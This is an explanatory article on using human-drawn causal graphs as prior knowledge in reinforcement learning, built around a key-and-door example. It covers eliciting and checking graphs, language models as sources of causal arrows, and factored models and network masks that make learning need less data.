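# Human causal graphs as prior knowledge in reinforcement learning: describing the environment and describing the desired behaviour

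## Reinforcement learning, causal graphs and the two kinds of prior

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, finance and medical treatment.

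The person who sets up the training usually knows a good deal that the agent does not, such as that keys open doors, or that a heater warms the room but warming the room does not switch on the heater. They can write this knowledge down as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A causal graph can describe how the environment works, in which case it is true or false, or how the agent should act, in which case it is a choice somebody made. The two kinds of graph can look identical, but they go wrong in different ways.

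### States, actions and reward

The running example is a small task. An agent starts in a room with a key on the floor and a locked door. The goal is behind the door. The walls are red or blue, and their colour can change between episodes (runs of the task from start to finish). The agent can move, pick things up and try the door. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Nothing else earns a reward.

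The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- the states s, here the agent's position, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open, and the colour of the walls;
- the actions a;
- the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s;
- the reward R(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

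"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. With γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches the goal on its tenth action has a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If it needs twenty actions, the return drops to about 0.14. Many algorithms also train a critic, which estimates the expected return from a given situation. The critic evaluates the policy's actions during training but does not choose actions itself.

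In the key task, an untrained agent has no reward to learn from until it has, by chance, found the key, carried it to the door, opened the door and reached the goal. Prior knowledge is an obvious way to improve sample efficiency, which is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps people. They built a platform game with a key and a door and gave each version to 120 players, without instructions. Players finished the original in 1.8 minutes on average, and nearly all of them went for the key first. When the researchers redrew the objects as plain coloured blocks, the average rose to 4.3 minutes and only 42 of the 120 reached the key before the door. When they hid every visual cue about objects, it rose to 20 minutes. In another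 version, the key and door looked like hazards and the real hazards looked like treats. Players took 6.1 minutes, longer than with the plain blocks, so misleading knowledge slowed them more than having none. The researchers also tested people and a learning program on a simpler game without a key. People needed roughly 3,000 actions with the normal pictures and 6,500 with the altered ones. The program needed about 4 million with either set, because it had no prior knowledge for the new pictures to disrupt.

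### Causal graphs and interventions

In a causal graph of the key task, four arrows run into "door open at the next step": from the door's present state, from holding the key, from the agent's position and from the action. Three run into "holding the key at the next step". No arrow leads from the colour of the walls to either. (Researchers call an MDP "factored" when its state consists of separate variables like these, each depending on only a few others.)

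The graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how. A structural causal model (SCM) adds an equation for each variable. The door's equation might say that the door is open at the next step if it is open now, or if the agent holds the key, stands at the door and chooses "open". *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines an SCM as having four parts: the variables inside the model, the background factors outside it, a function that computes each inside variable from its direct causes and background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. Here the background factors would include whatever determines the colour of the walls, and perhaps a lock that jams one time in a hundred.

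Bareinboim and colleagues also point out that the assumptions in a causal graph lie in its missing arrows, which newcomers often overlook. Leaving out an arrow from wall colour to door rules out an influence, whereas including one from key to door only allows that the key may matter. Specifying that the key opens the door also requires the equation.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the graph, this means deleting the arrows into that variable, fixing its value and leaving every other mechanism alone. It is written do(X = x) and differs from ordinary conditioning. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with scurvy. P(healthy | fruit) is the probability of health among sailors who happened to eat fruit, while P(healthy | do(fruit)) is the probability across the whole crew if they were all made to eat it. Fixing a value outright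 is a hard intervention. A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from all of them. Running a policy is generally a soft intervention. It replaces whatever mechanism previously set the action with the agent's own decision rule, and the door, the key and the floor work as before.

### A fact about the door, a rule about the walls

A prior, in the broad sense that matters here, is anything people supply before training that does not come from the agent's own data. "The key opens the door" is an environment prior: knowledge about how the world responds to actions. "Do not rely on the colour of the walls when choosing" is a behaviour prior: knowledge or preference about how the agent should act. (Some papers use the phrase "behaviour prior" more narrowly, for a learned distribution over actions.)

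Both kinds of prior can be expressed by leaving an arrow out of the graph. Omitting the arrow from wall colour to door claims that wall colour doesn't directly affect the lock, while omitting the arrow from wall colour to action requires that the policy not depend directly on wall colour. The designer chooses the equation that determines the action, and so can make the second graph true by building the agent that way. Nature or the game's programmer sets the equation for the door, so the first graph is true only if the lock already works as the graph describes.

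The agent's experience can therefore refute the equation for the door, but not the rule about the walls. If the agent tries the door without the key and it opens, that single transition refutes the equation. If locks sometimes jam or fail, one odd result proves little, but a few hundred attempts would settle the matter. If blue walls turn out to mean that the key is always in the left-hand corner, the agent's data would show that the colour is useful, and an agent that ignores it would take longer to find the key. The rule still wouldn't be false, and its author may still want it, for example because the robot will end up working in buildings with white walls. That reason is itself a factual belief, and a visit to the buildings could prove it wrong, but that would only make the rule unwise.

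Restricting a policy to the current state can greatly reduce its performance. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a two-stage medical treatment in which the outcome is good exactly when the second treatment matches the patient's initial condition. A policy that can use the initial condition achieves an expected outcome of 1, while one restricted to the patient's current condition achieves 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and more data will not raise it.

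Their general framework specifies a learning task by how the agent gathers data (by watching or by acting), what it may assume about the structure of the environment, which policies it may choose among, and what counts as reward. An environment prior supplies structural assumptions, while a behaviour prior narrows the set of policies or changes the reward. Bareinboim and colleagues mostly think of the policy set as limited by what the agent can observe and control. A designer who withholds the wall colour on principle also limits the policy set, and the mathematics of finding the best remaining policy is the same.

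### Where the graph enters training

What a graph describes is a separate question from where in the training process somebody uses it, and existing surveys mostly sort methods by where the knowledge is used. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) classifies prior knowledge by its source, its representation and where it enters the learning pipeline, and treats the last two as independent. It does not classify knowledge by whether it states a fact or a preference. It defines knowledge as validated information, which suits a law of physics better than a preference, although it mentions natural laws and security guidelines side by side as constraints a model might have to meet. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) likewise groups "domain concepts" and "behavioural constraints" together as general constraints that a person gives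 before training. It separately classifies advice by whether it acts on the reward, the value estimates, the policy or the final decision.

Crossing the two questions for the key task gives something like this:

| Where it enters | "The key opens the door" | "Do not rely on the colour of the walls" |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the environment | The part that predicts the door reads only the door, key, position and action | The agent practises in simulated rooms with randomly coloured walls |
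| Reward | Picking up the key earns a small bonus | The agent pays a penalty if repainting the walls would change its action |
| Available actions | "Open" is unavailable without the key | Little use, since colour can still sway the choice among the remaining actions |
| Inputs of the policy | The policy receives only variables that can affect the door or the goal | The policy does not receive the colour |
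| Inputs of the critic | The critic receives the same short list | The critic may keep the colour, because it does not choose actions |

Removing a variable can mean different things depending on which part of the system it is removed from. Deleting wall colour from the environment model's inputs implies that colour never affects what happens next, which is false if blue rooms have slippery floors. Deleting it from the policy's inputs only imposes a rule that the policy must not use colour. A designer who removes colour from the whole system as a precaution is therefore also making a factual claim about the environment, perhaps without noticing.

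Designers can also mistakenly encode a fact about the environment as a rule about behaviour, and this is the more common mistake. Making "open" unavailable to an agent without the key limits what the agent may do, although it looks like a restatement of what everyone knows about locks. It turns the fact that an attempt without the key fails into a rule against trying. This adds the judgement that failed attempts are not worth making, which is usually sensible. But suppose that in one room out of ten the door is shut but not locked. An agent that holds the fact as part of its model can try the door, find that it opens and correct the model. An agent under the rule fetches the key every time, so it never makes the one observation that could expose the mistake.

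### What a graph can add

An agent that tries the door a hundred times with the key and a hundred times without it has run an experiment, and it needs no diagram to read the result. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, make this precise. They prove that if the learner observes all the direct causes of the actions in its data, then conditioning on an action and intervening to take it give the same probabilities:

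P(outcome | observations, a) = P(outcome | observations, do(a)).

The equality also applies to rewards, transitions and expected returns, and it holds even if nobody gives the agent a correct graph. An agent learning online meets the condition because its own program picks its actions from its own observations, even if it sometimes moves at random to explore. The condition also holds when nothing relevant is hidden from anyone, as in recorded games of Go, and when the policy being evaluated produced the data.

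For an online agent, the main benefit of a causal graph is that it reduces the amount of data needed. If the walls came in ten colours, an agent that kept a separate estimate for every state would have to learn about the door ten times. With a graph that has no arrow from colour to door, it would have to learn only once. Schulte and Poupart list eliminating irrelevant variables among the benefits that remain in online learning, along with splitting one large prediction problem into small local mechanisms.

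They also find that conditional probabilities cannot answer hindsight questions, even online. Suppose that in half of all episodes the lock is jammed from start to finish. An agent with the key walks past the door, then comes back later and opens it. Before the second visit, the probability that the door would have opened the first time was one half. Afterwards it is one, because the lock evidently wasn't jammed. An SCM supports that inference, and the agent can add the imagined success to its training data. Schulte and Poupart cite experiments in which reconstructed transitions of this kind sped up learning, so the gain is again in data efficiency.

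An agent that learns from a log of somebody else's behaviour can be misled by a cause that the log does not record. Suppose half the keys are bent and a bent key never works. A human player could see which keys were bent and tried the door only with straight ones, so every attempt in the log succeeds. The log does not record the shape of the key. An agent that learns from it that keys always work, and so tries every key, will succeed only half the time. The shape of the key is an unobserved confounder, a hidden common cause of the player's action and the result.

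In the notation of da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, with u for the hidden cause, the two quantities are

E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s).

The two lines differ only in their weights. Every key in the logged attempts is straight, so the first line gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 for the chance of opening the door. Half of all keys are straight, so the second line gives 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½. An agent that tried keys itself would find the ½ chance without help, even if it could not tell a bent key from a straight one.

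Such bias can reverse the ranking of actions as well as inflate estimates of their value. In a hypothetical clinic described by Bareinboim and colleagues, physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else, and the records omit age. Younger patients recover more often on either treatment. If 40% of the whole population would recover on A and 30% on B, the recorded recovery rates are 0% for A and 37.5% for B. A learner that relied on these records would choose B, the worse treatment.

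A graph that marks the common cause shows how to correct for it. If the log records that cause and contains each action at each of its values, the learner can compute results separately for each value and average them with the weights in the second formula. Suppose the log recorded the shape of the key and the player had occasionally tried a bent one. The success rates would be 1 for straight keys and 0 for bent ones, and since half of all keys are bent, the average would be ½. Adding the missing column to the two logs above would not be enough, because the player never tried a bent key, and the physicians never gave A to a younger patient or B to one of the oldest. If the log does not record the common cause, the graph may show only that the log can't provide the answer. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for an MDP with hidden common causes of this kind, there is always another environment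 that would produce the same logged transitions and rewards but respond differently to the agent's actions, so a longer log would not help. The learner then needs experiments or further assumptions. Deng and colleagues caution that causal methods are only as reliable as their assumptions. If the person drawing the graph had forgotten that keys can bend, the learner would have had no reason to doubt the success rate of 1 in the player's log.

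## Getting a causal graph from people and checking it

Someone who forgets that keys can bend makes a mistake before drawing any arrows, because the list of variables is incomplete. Choosing the variables also sets the level of detail. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) compare two accounts of a broken vase. In one, the impact spreads cracks through a network of countless molecules, and in the other, the cat knocked the vase off a shelf. At the level of cats and vases, most events have only a few causes. A graph for the key task works at that level too, with a variable for "holding the key" and none for the pixels on the screen. A programmer then has to write code that determines from the pixels whether the agent holds the key.

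### Asking for arrows

Once the variables are fixed, an interviewer can go through them in pairs and ask whether one directly affects the other, and in which direction. Ten variables make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025) describes asking about every pair as infeasible even for graphs of moderate size. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses asking which of two variables comes earlier in the causal order, which takes less effort. This approach is more robust to mistakes, but it doesn't show which influences are direct.

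Whether one variable directly affects another is hard to judge because it depends on which other variables are in the graph. Holding the key directly affects reaching the goal if the graph has no variable for the door. If the graph includes "door open", holding the key affects reaching the goal through that variable instead. For this reason, Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, assume that an expert will usually reject an arrow only if no causal route, direct or indirect, seems plausible.

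People can also describe a whole system in words or draw it. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews how well this works. Andre and colleagues (2024) asked people what had caused inflation to rise, and two assistants turned each written answer into a graph. When one assistant drew a particular arrow, the other drew it 77% of the time. They produced identical graphs for 51% of the answers. When one assistant's graph contained an indirect effect, the other's matched it only 21% of the time.

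Drawing a causal graph avoids the translation, but the drawing may not match what the person believes. Ambuehl and Huang (2025) let people interact with a three-variable system for 100 rounds, then asked them to draw it and estimate its probabilities. The estimates predicted people's choices well, but the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the estimates. This is one experiment on a tiny system, and Ambuehl and colleagues found little other evidence that compares the methods.

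### Two meanings of a missing arrow

A missing arrow in a causal graph can mean that the expert thinks there is no effect or that the expert doesn't know. Lin and colleagues contrast two ways of drawing the graph. If the expert starts with every possible arrow and crosses some out, each missing arrow is a deliberate claim. Starting from an empty page is easier, particularly when few variables affect each other, but the finished graph doesn't distinguish pairs the expert rejected from pairs the expert never considered.

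Misreading the missing arrows in a graph can harm learning, whether the program treats them as "no effect" or as "not known". Suppose nobody thought about the temperature of the room. If the program treats the missing arrow from temperature to the door as "no effect", it doesn't use temperature to predict the door. The agent then can't learn that the lock freezes in winter, however many winters its data covers. If the program treats every missing arrow as "not known", it may have to learn about the door separately for each wall colour, and the graph no longer saves any data.

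The file that stores the graph therefore needs separate marks for arrows that are present, absent and unknown. *GUIDE* (Roy, Devharish and colleagues, 2025) enters 1 for a trusted arrow and −1 for a pair left open. *KCRL* (Hasan and Gani, 2022) lets experts specify which arrows must be present and which must be absent, and penalises a search program whenever its candidate graph violates either requirement.

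### Confidence and disagreement

An expert who is certain and an expert who is guessing may draw the same arrow, so it helps to record their confidence too. Lin and colleagues questioned 20 people about the Asia network, a standard test graph with eight variables that links smoking and travel to lung disease. Some people gave extreme scores for almost every pair of variables, while others' scores varied from pair to pair. High confidence does not necessarily mean high accuracy. Lin and colleagues give the example of a lung specialist who knows nothing about the effects of travel and a general practitioner who has an uncertain opinion on everything. A simple vote that counted the specialist's silence as a "no" would ignore the difference between the two doctors.

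One way to combine experts' answers is to build a graph for each person and merge the graphs. This is simple, but it discards each person's doubts and handles contradictions poorly. The alternative is to fit a single graph to all the answers while estimating how reliable each person is and how hard each question is. This makes better use of partial answers but needs more computation. Merged answers can also form a loop that no expert believed in, so the fitting procedure has to penalise or forbid loops. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes but doesn't correct a misconception that everyone shares.

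Expert time is scarce, and some questions are worth more than others. Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, keep a collection of candidate graphs, each with a probability, and treat the expert's answers as noisy. They choose the pair of variables with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over graphs of H(answer | graph)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two graphs are equally likely and the expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If only one graph contains an arrow, the expert is equally likely to say yes or no when asked about it, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. The expert's errors account for 0.47 bits of that, so the answer gives 0.53 bits of information about which graph is correct. If both graphs contain the arrow, the uncertainty in the answer comes entirely from the expert's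 errors, so asking gives no information.

On a graph of 11 proteins, 40 such questions brought the estimate about 14 corrections closer to the published 17-arrow graph. That is a lot of questions for 11 proteins, which make only 55 pairs, and the "expert" was a program that drew its answers from the published graph. The proof that the method finds the right graph also assumes that the expert's most likely answer is correct for every pair. A person with a firm misconception violates this assumption, and asking them again only reinforces the mistake.

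### How good people's graphs are

Lange and Kording argue that people build causal models to act, so the models are approximate, incomplete and fitted to a particular goal. A locksmith and a cleaner would draw different graphs of the same door, and each graph might suit the person who drew it. A designer who wants a graph for a robot should therefore ask someone whose goals resemble the robot's.

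People's accuracy in identifying causal graphs varies between experiments. Ambuehl and colleagues report that participants in a 2015 study by Coenen and colleagues chose the correct one of two three-variable graphs 87% of the time when they could intervene freely. In a 2004 study by Lagnado and Sloman, people who watched 50 trials without intervening and chose among five graphs did no better than chance. People also tend to add a direct arrow from the start of a chain to its end. That mistake is fairly minor, because an extra arrow only allows for an influence, though the learner then needs some more data. Overlooking a variable is worse, and experience may not correct it, because people who never attend to a factor can grow more convinced that the factors they do track are the important ones. These experiments mostly use artificial systems and last a single session, so they are weak evidence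 of how well an engineer can describe a familiar machine.

### Advice during learning

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) lets an expert add variables after training has begun. In its example, an agent has learnt which seed and fertiliser to use for barley. One year the crop comes up deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent had no variable for fungus and no action for applying fungicide, and it probably would not have discovered either by planting for more seasons.

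In the experiments, the expert is a program that knows the whole problem and watches the agent. By default it volunteers advice only if more than 50 steps have passed since its last advice and the agent has chosen badly in over 90% of them. It then names an action that would have been better. Each message may contain at most one term that is new to the agent, because several at once would create more possible graphs than the agent could search. The agent also asks the expert questions when two pieces of advice seem to conflict, when the outcomes it knows about can't explain a difference in reward, or when it can't find anything that a variable affects.

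When the agent hears of a new variable, it copies each set of causes it was considering for each existing variable, adds the new variable to the copy, and moves a tenth of the original's probability to the copy. For example, if a set had probability 0.6, the original now has 0.54 and the copy has 0.06. The agent discards its old records because they contain no values for the new variable, but it keeps the probabilities it estimated from them as a starting point.

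Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten random problems with 21 variables, of which it knew two at the start. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50, and they measured how much expected reward the agent lost per decision compared with the best policy. After 3,000 steps it lost 0.34 on its best problem and 0.97 on its worst. An agent that ignored everything outside its first model lost 1.85 and 3.05, and one that knew all the variables from the start lost 0.08 and 0.03. More advice did not help overall. An expert that interrupted at almost every mistake cut the total reward on the best problem from about 70,000 to 49,000, because each message used up one of the agent's turns.

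The agent also came close to the best policy on the barley problem, although one of the graphs it learned omitted weeds and infestation and reversed the arrow between nitrogen and protein. Good behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a graph is right. The expert here never made mistakes and used a formal language, and each problem involved a single decision. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes, 2019) extended the approach to sequences of decisions, with a guarantee that the agent converges to near-optimal behaviour.

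### Testing a graph against records and by acting

Missing arrows make a graph testable. If the graph has no arrow from wall colour to the door, the door should open equally often in red and blue rooms when we compare recorded steps with the same key, position, action and door state. A clear difference is evidence against the graph.

Records can't fully test a graph. A graph with every possible arrow implies no such equalities, so this check can never refute it. Different graphs can also imply the same equalities. For example, "X affects Y, which affects Z" and "Y affects both X and Z" both make X and Z independent once Y is known. The order of events often settles which way an arrow points, but it doesn't show what would happen in situations that never occur in the log, such as an attempt with a bent key.

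An agent can create the missing situations. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) built a grid world in which the agent eats food to stay alive and collects keys to open chests. In two of their three layouts, the agent usually picks up a key before it eats. It also sometimes sees food where there is none, so "food, while holding a key" predicts better health more reliably than food alone. A model fitted to these episodes contains a false arrow from keys to health.

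Volodin and colleagues then replaced the agent's usual reward with one that pays for evidence against the model. They tried three versions:

- *Edge* tests one arrow, from fᵢ to fⱼ. If the model has fᵢ raising fⱼ, the reward is fᵢ − fⱼ, so the agent earns most by combining a high supposed cause with a low supposed effect, such as many keys and poor health.
- *Node* pays the agent for setting one variable to a chosen value while otherwise behaving much as before.
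- *Loss* pays the agent whenever the model predicts badly.

They trained the agent on the new reward, added its episodes to the old data, refitted the model and repeated the cycle. The informative episodes are those in which the agent uses up its key on a chest and then eats, because its health improves when it no longer has a key.

When the items were placed at random, random actions were enough to find the correct graph. In the other two layouts, random actions and training on the ordinary reward almost never found it, while the new rewards found it more often. *Loss* did better than *Edge* and *Node* on the fixed layout because those two require first picking the right arrow or variable to test. The evidence comes from one small game with hand-coded variables, and the experiments tested whether the graph was recovered but not whether the agent then played better. The method also needs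 an environment where experiments are safe.

### Language models as experts

A language model can answer thousands of questions about arrows without getting tired. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, put about 2.5 million to 12 open-weight models, covering six published graphs. These are the averages for the five larger models:

| Graph | Proposed arrows that were correct | True arrows found |
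|---|---|---|
| AsiaM | 60.8% | 83.0% |
| COVID | 41.2% | 54.5% |
| River Status | 21.6% | 59.7% |
| Hepar2 | 8.6% | 59.3% |
| Coal Gasifier | 6.9% | 50.5% |
| Munin1 | 1.8% | 48.0% |

The models produced far too many arrows, especially on large graphs such as Munin1, which has 186 variables. They gave a direct arrow for 40.0% of the pairs with only an indirect link and for 36.0% of the pairs whose true arrow runs the other way, compared with 28.2% of other pairs without an arrow. In over 80% of the mistakes on indirect and reversed pairs, the model gave a confidence of at least 80%. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

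Tench and Demeester cite earlier research in which language models judged the direction of a causal link quite well but struggled to tell causation from correlation. In their own method, algorithms propose the arrows from data, and the expert, who may be a person or a language model, gives an opinion only where the algorithms disagree. The good results on direction are compatible with the many reversed arrows that Kumar and colleagues found, because the questions differ. Choosing between two directions for an arrow known to exist is easier than judging a single proposed arrow, where "no" is usually correct.

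Some of the good scores may come from memorisation. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models could reconstruct common test graphs well enough to suggest that they had memorised them. Kumar and colleagues found signs of familiarity only with AsiaM, their easiest graph. But memorisation can't explain all the good scores. In *IGDA* (2025), a model that finished training in 2023 did well on a brain graph published in July 2024. *DMCD* (2026), which uses a language model to draft graphs from descriptions of the variables, found no sign of memorisation in its own probes. Kumar and colleagues recommend treating a model's arrows as soft suggestions and checking them against outside evidence. This advice suits a learner that can drop a bad arrow, and it rules out copying the model's graph directly into an agent.

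### Reviewing a behaviour graph

These tests apply only to environment graphs, because data can't refute a rule such as "do not rely on the colour of the walls". A programmer can repaint the walls and see whether the agent acts differently, but that tests whether the agent follows the rule. People have to judge whether the rule is a good one by watching how the agent behaves under it. If the rule makes the agent slow to find keys, they can accept the delay or drop the rule.

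The author of a behaviour graph should still mark what each missing arrow means, since having no arrow from colour to action could mean that using colour is prohibited or that nobody has decided. A test can settle a disagreement between experts about whether a key opens a lock, but not one between a robot's owners about whether it may use wall colour. Somebody with the authority to do so has to decide, and weighting the owners' answers by reliability makes no sense because there is no correct answer to estimate.

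## Building an environment graph into the learner

A designer who trusts an environment graph can use it to reduce what the agent has to learn. The most direct way is to replace one large model of the environment with a small model for each variable.

### One small model per variable

Without a graph, a transition model has to give a probability to every complete next state. With a complete graph, it splits into a product:

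P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′₁ | pa₁) × P(s′₂ | pa₂) × … × P(s′ₙ | paₙ)

Here s′ᵢ is the value of variable i at the next step, and paᵢ is the present values of its parents, the variables with an arrow into it. The action can also be a parent. In the key task, the model for the door takes only the door's four parents as input.

A task with ten yes-or-no variables and one yes-or-no action has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and 2,048 combinations of state and action. For each combination, a full table lists the probabilities of 1,024 next states, of which only 1,023 are free because the probabilities add up to 1. The full table therefore has 2,048 × 1,023 = 2,095,104 free numbers. If each variable has three parents in the graph, its own table has 2³ = 8 rows with one number in each, the probability of "yes", so the ten tables have 80 numbers in total.

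The saving comes from two assumptions. Writing the model as a product assumes that the ten variables change independently of each other, given the present state and the action. With this assumption alone, each variable could still depend on all eleven present values, and the model would need 10 × 2,048 = 20,480 numbers. The missing arrows add the assumption that each variable depends on only some of those values, which reduces the count to 80.

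The independence assumption fails when one chance event affects two variables in the same step. Suppose the key snaps in the lock in one attempt out of ten, leaving the agent without a key and the door shut. One small model correctly predicts a 10% chance of losing the key, and another correctly predicts a 90% chance that the door opens. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 9% chance that the key snaps and the door opens, which never happens. The designer can fix this by adding an arrow between the two next-step variables.

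Smaller tables also need less experience to learn. If 10,000 steps of experience were spread evenly, each row of the full table would receive about five, far too few to estimate the chances of 1,024 outcomes. Each row of a small table would receive 1,250, because every step is an example for all ten small models. An unnecessary fourth parent would double one variable's table from 8 rows to 16, so a few extra arrows do little harm.

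*Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) turned this intuition into a guarantee about regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with the best policy. Any algorithm designed to work on every MDP has regret that grows at least in proportion to √(SAT) on some MDP, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. Such an algorithm needs a number of steps proportional to S × A to guarantee a near-optimal policy. Osband and Van Roy prove that an algorithm that knows the factored structure can achieve regret that grows only polynomially with the number of parameters in the factored model. With twenty yes-or-no variables and one yes-or-no action, S × A is about 2.1 million, while a factored model with three parents per variable has 160 parameters.

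A small model can still require a complex policy, because the best action can depend on any variable with a path of arrows to the reward, however long. In the key task, only the agent's position directly affects the reward, but holding the key affects the door, and the door affects where the agent can go. The best action can therefore depend on whether the agent holds the key.

### Blocking inputs in a neural network

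Tables are impractical when variables such as speed or angle can take any value, and most current agents use neural networks instead. In *FactoredRL*, Balaji, Christodoulou and colleagues (2020) showed how to build the same graph into a network. They write the graph as a grid of ones and zeros, with a one wherever an input affects an output. To predict each output, the program zeroes the inputs that have no arrow to it, runs the network and keeps only that output. The program then joins the results, and training proceeds as usual.

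The main test is Multi-CartPole, in which the agent balances several poles on separate carts by pushing each cart left or right. The reward at each step is the share of poles that are upright. A person can easily see that the poles don't affect each other, but an ordinary network has to learn this. With eight carts, the network has 2⁸ = 256 combinations of pushes to choose from.

Balaji and colleagues put the masks in three parts of the learner. In one version, they masked an environment model, which a search program used to simulate possible moves. In another, they masked the network that estimates the return of each action. The total estimate became the sum of one estimate per pole, so eight poles needed 16 outputs (two pushes for each pole) instead of 256. They also masked the policy in PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Each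 push then depended only on the state of its own cart and pole.

The masked networks reached the ordinary networks' final scores much sooner:

| Task | What the masks restricted | Share of the ordinary network's training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 poles | Environment model | 25% |
| 8 poles | Environment model | 10% |
| Simplified taxi game | Environment model | 60% |
| Flipping 8 bits to match a target | Return estimates | 10% |
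| Flipping 8 bits to match a target | Policy | 46% |
| 4 poles | Policy | 32% |
| 8 poles | Policy | 22% |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | Policy | 35% |
| Ant (walking robot) | Policy | 61% |
| Humanoid (walking robot) | Policy | 64% |

When the masks restricted the return estimates on the pole task, the factored network levelled off within 300,000 steps, while the ordinary one had not improved after a million. Each experiment consisted of five training runs with different random seeds. The gains are largest on the pole and bit tasks, which suit the method best because they consist of completely separate pieces. Balaji and colleagues wrote every graph by hand and assumed it was accurate, so their results don't show how much a mistaken arrow would harm learning.

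Masks on a policy are rules about behaviour rather than claims about the environment. With separate poles and a reward that adds up over them, the masks do no harm, because the state of one pole is useless for balancing another. The robots' masks let the state of each joint influence only that joint's own motor, although the joints belong to one body and a swinging hip moves the knee. This restriction is not justified by the physics. It seems to have helped because simpler policies are easier to find, which makes it a prior about behaviour, even though it comes from a drawing of the robot. It could also limit how well the robot eventually walks, although the masked policies at least matched the ordinary ones.

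Masking a policy so that it receives only the direct causes of the reward can remove information the agent needs. In the key task, the policy would receive the agent's position but not whether the agent held the key, so the agent could not tell whether to look for the key or head for the door. The safe choice is to include every variable with a path to the reward.

Even a correct minimal list may not be the best input for a neural network. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026) gives a rule for using a causal graph over time to find the smallest set of observations that is enough to predict what comes next. In its experiments with deep networks, however, agents learned better from a deliberately redundant set, in which some inputs repeated information about relevant causes. This suggests that designers should not trim relevant inputs to the bare minimum, but it does not support keeping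 irrelevant ones such as the colour of the walls.

Other researchers use similar masks without a human-provided graph. In *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) estimate from the agent's own data which variables affect the reward, and report better results than existing methods across 39 control tasks. This supports using causal structure, but it doesn't test whether human knowledge helps.

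Cao and colleagues also use the estimated structure to create extra training data, by taking variables that don't affect the reward and swapping their values between recorded steps. In the key task, a program could take a step from a red room, change the colour to blue and add the result to the data. But swapping a variable that has no arrow to the reward isn't always valid. "Holding the key" has no such arrow, and swapping it would produce records of locked doors opening without a key.

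### Many actions that work through a few variables

Splitting the state into variables does not help much when there are too many actions and each affects everything. Lu, Meisami and Tewari (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Prior Causal Knowledge*, give the example of a company that sends marketing emails. It can vary the product, text, time of day and purpose, and every choice may affect both the customer's loyalty and the sale. An email with ten features and three options for each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, and an ordinary learner treats each one as a separate action.

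Lu and colleagues assume that the emails work only through a few key variables, such as the customer's interest in the product and how good the price seems. The company can't set these variables directly, but it observes them after sending the email. If z stands for their values, the transition model becomes

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_z P(s′ | s, z) P(z | s, a).

The reward splits in the same way. With three key variables at three levels each, z has 27 possible values. The learner has to find out what follows from each value in each state, and it can combine evidence from different emails that produced the same z. It then chooses the email with the highest estimated return, after adding a bonus for values of z it has rarely seen so that it keeps exploring.

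The algorithm requires a lot of prior knowledge, though not the detailed graph between the email features and the key variables. It needs to know which variables are the key ones, and it needs P(z | s, a), the probability that each email in each state produces each combination of key-variable values. For 59,049 emails and 27 combinations, that is about 1.5 million free parameters per state, unless a simpler formula generates them. A company might estimate such a formula from past campaigns, but few experts could write it down from memory.

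The theoretical gain also depends on the number of states. If an episode lasts H steps and Z is the number of combinations of key variables, the guarantees compare as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

- with the causal knowledge, regret of at most HS√(ZT);
- for a comparable standard algorithm, regret of at most H√(SAT).

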